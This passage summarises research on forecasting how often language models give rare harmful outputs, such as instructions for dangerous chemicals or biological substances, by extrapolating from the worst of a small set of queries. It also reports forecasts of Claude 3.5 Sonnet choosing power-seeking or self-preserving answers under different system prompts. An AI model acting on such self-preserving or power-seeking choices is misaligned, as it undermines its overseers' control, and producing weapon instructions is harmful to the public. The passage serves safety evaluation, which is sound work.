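For the worst of n queries, −log p falls as a power of n, so it shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 per cent, for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 per cent for 100,000.

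Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the results for up to 90,000 others, or for simulated deployments of up to 500,000. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this can be calculated from the tested model's output probabilities without repeated sampling.

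They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a Gaussian to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are average absolute differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecasts are typically off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Top-ten fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
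| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The top-ten fit underestimated it in 34 per cent of cases and the log-normal fit in 72 per cent. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety forecast. The log-normal fit has the same weakness as the Gaussian baseline of Wu and colleagues, since both estimate the tail from the mean and variance of the whole sample.

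In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 responses per query and checking for a keyword anywhere in each one. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75 per cent of cases. The team also forecast how often different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the share of prompts that did so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal fit.

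These estimates are much less accurate than those of cumulant propagation, which had an error of 30 per cent, but they concern trained language models and realistic kinds of harm. The method does not need Gaussian inputs or access to the weights, but it does need queries with measurable elicitation probabilities, and the tail must already have taken its limiting form among the ten highest scores. Because the fit uses only ten points, it also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set.

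Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Their largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. They expect the same line to extend that far but did not test it. They also did not test changes in the query distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.
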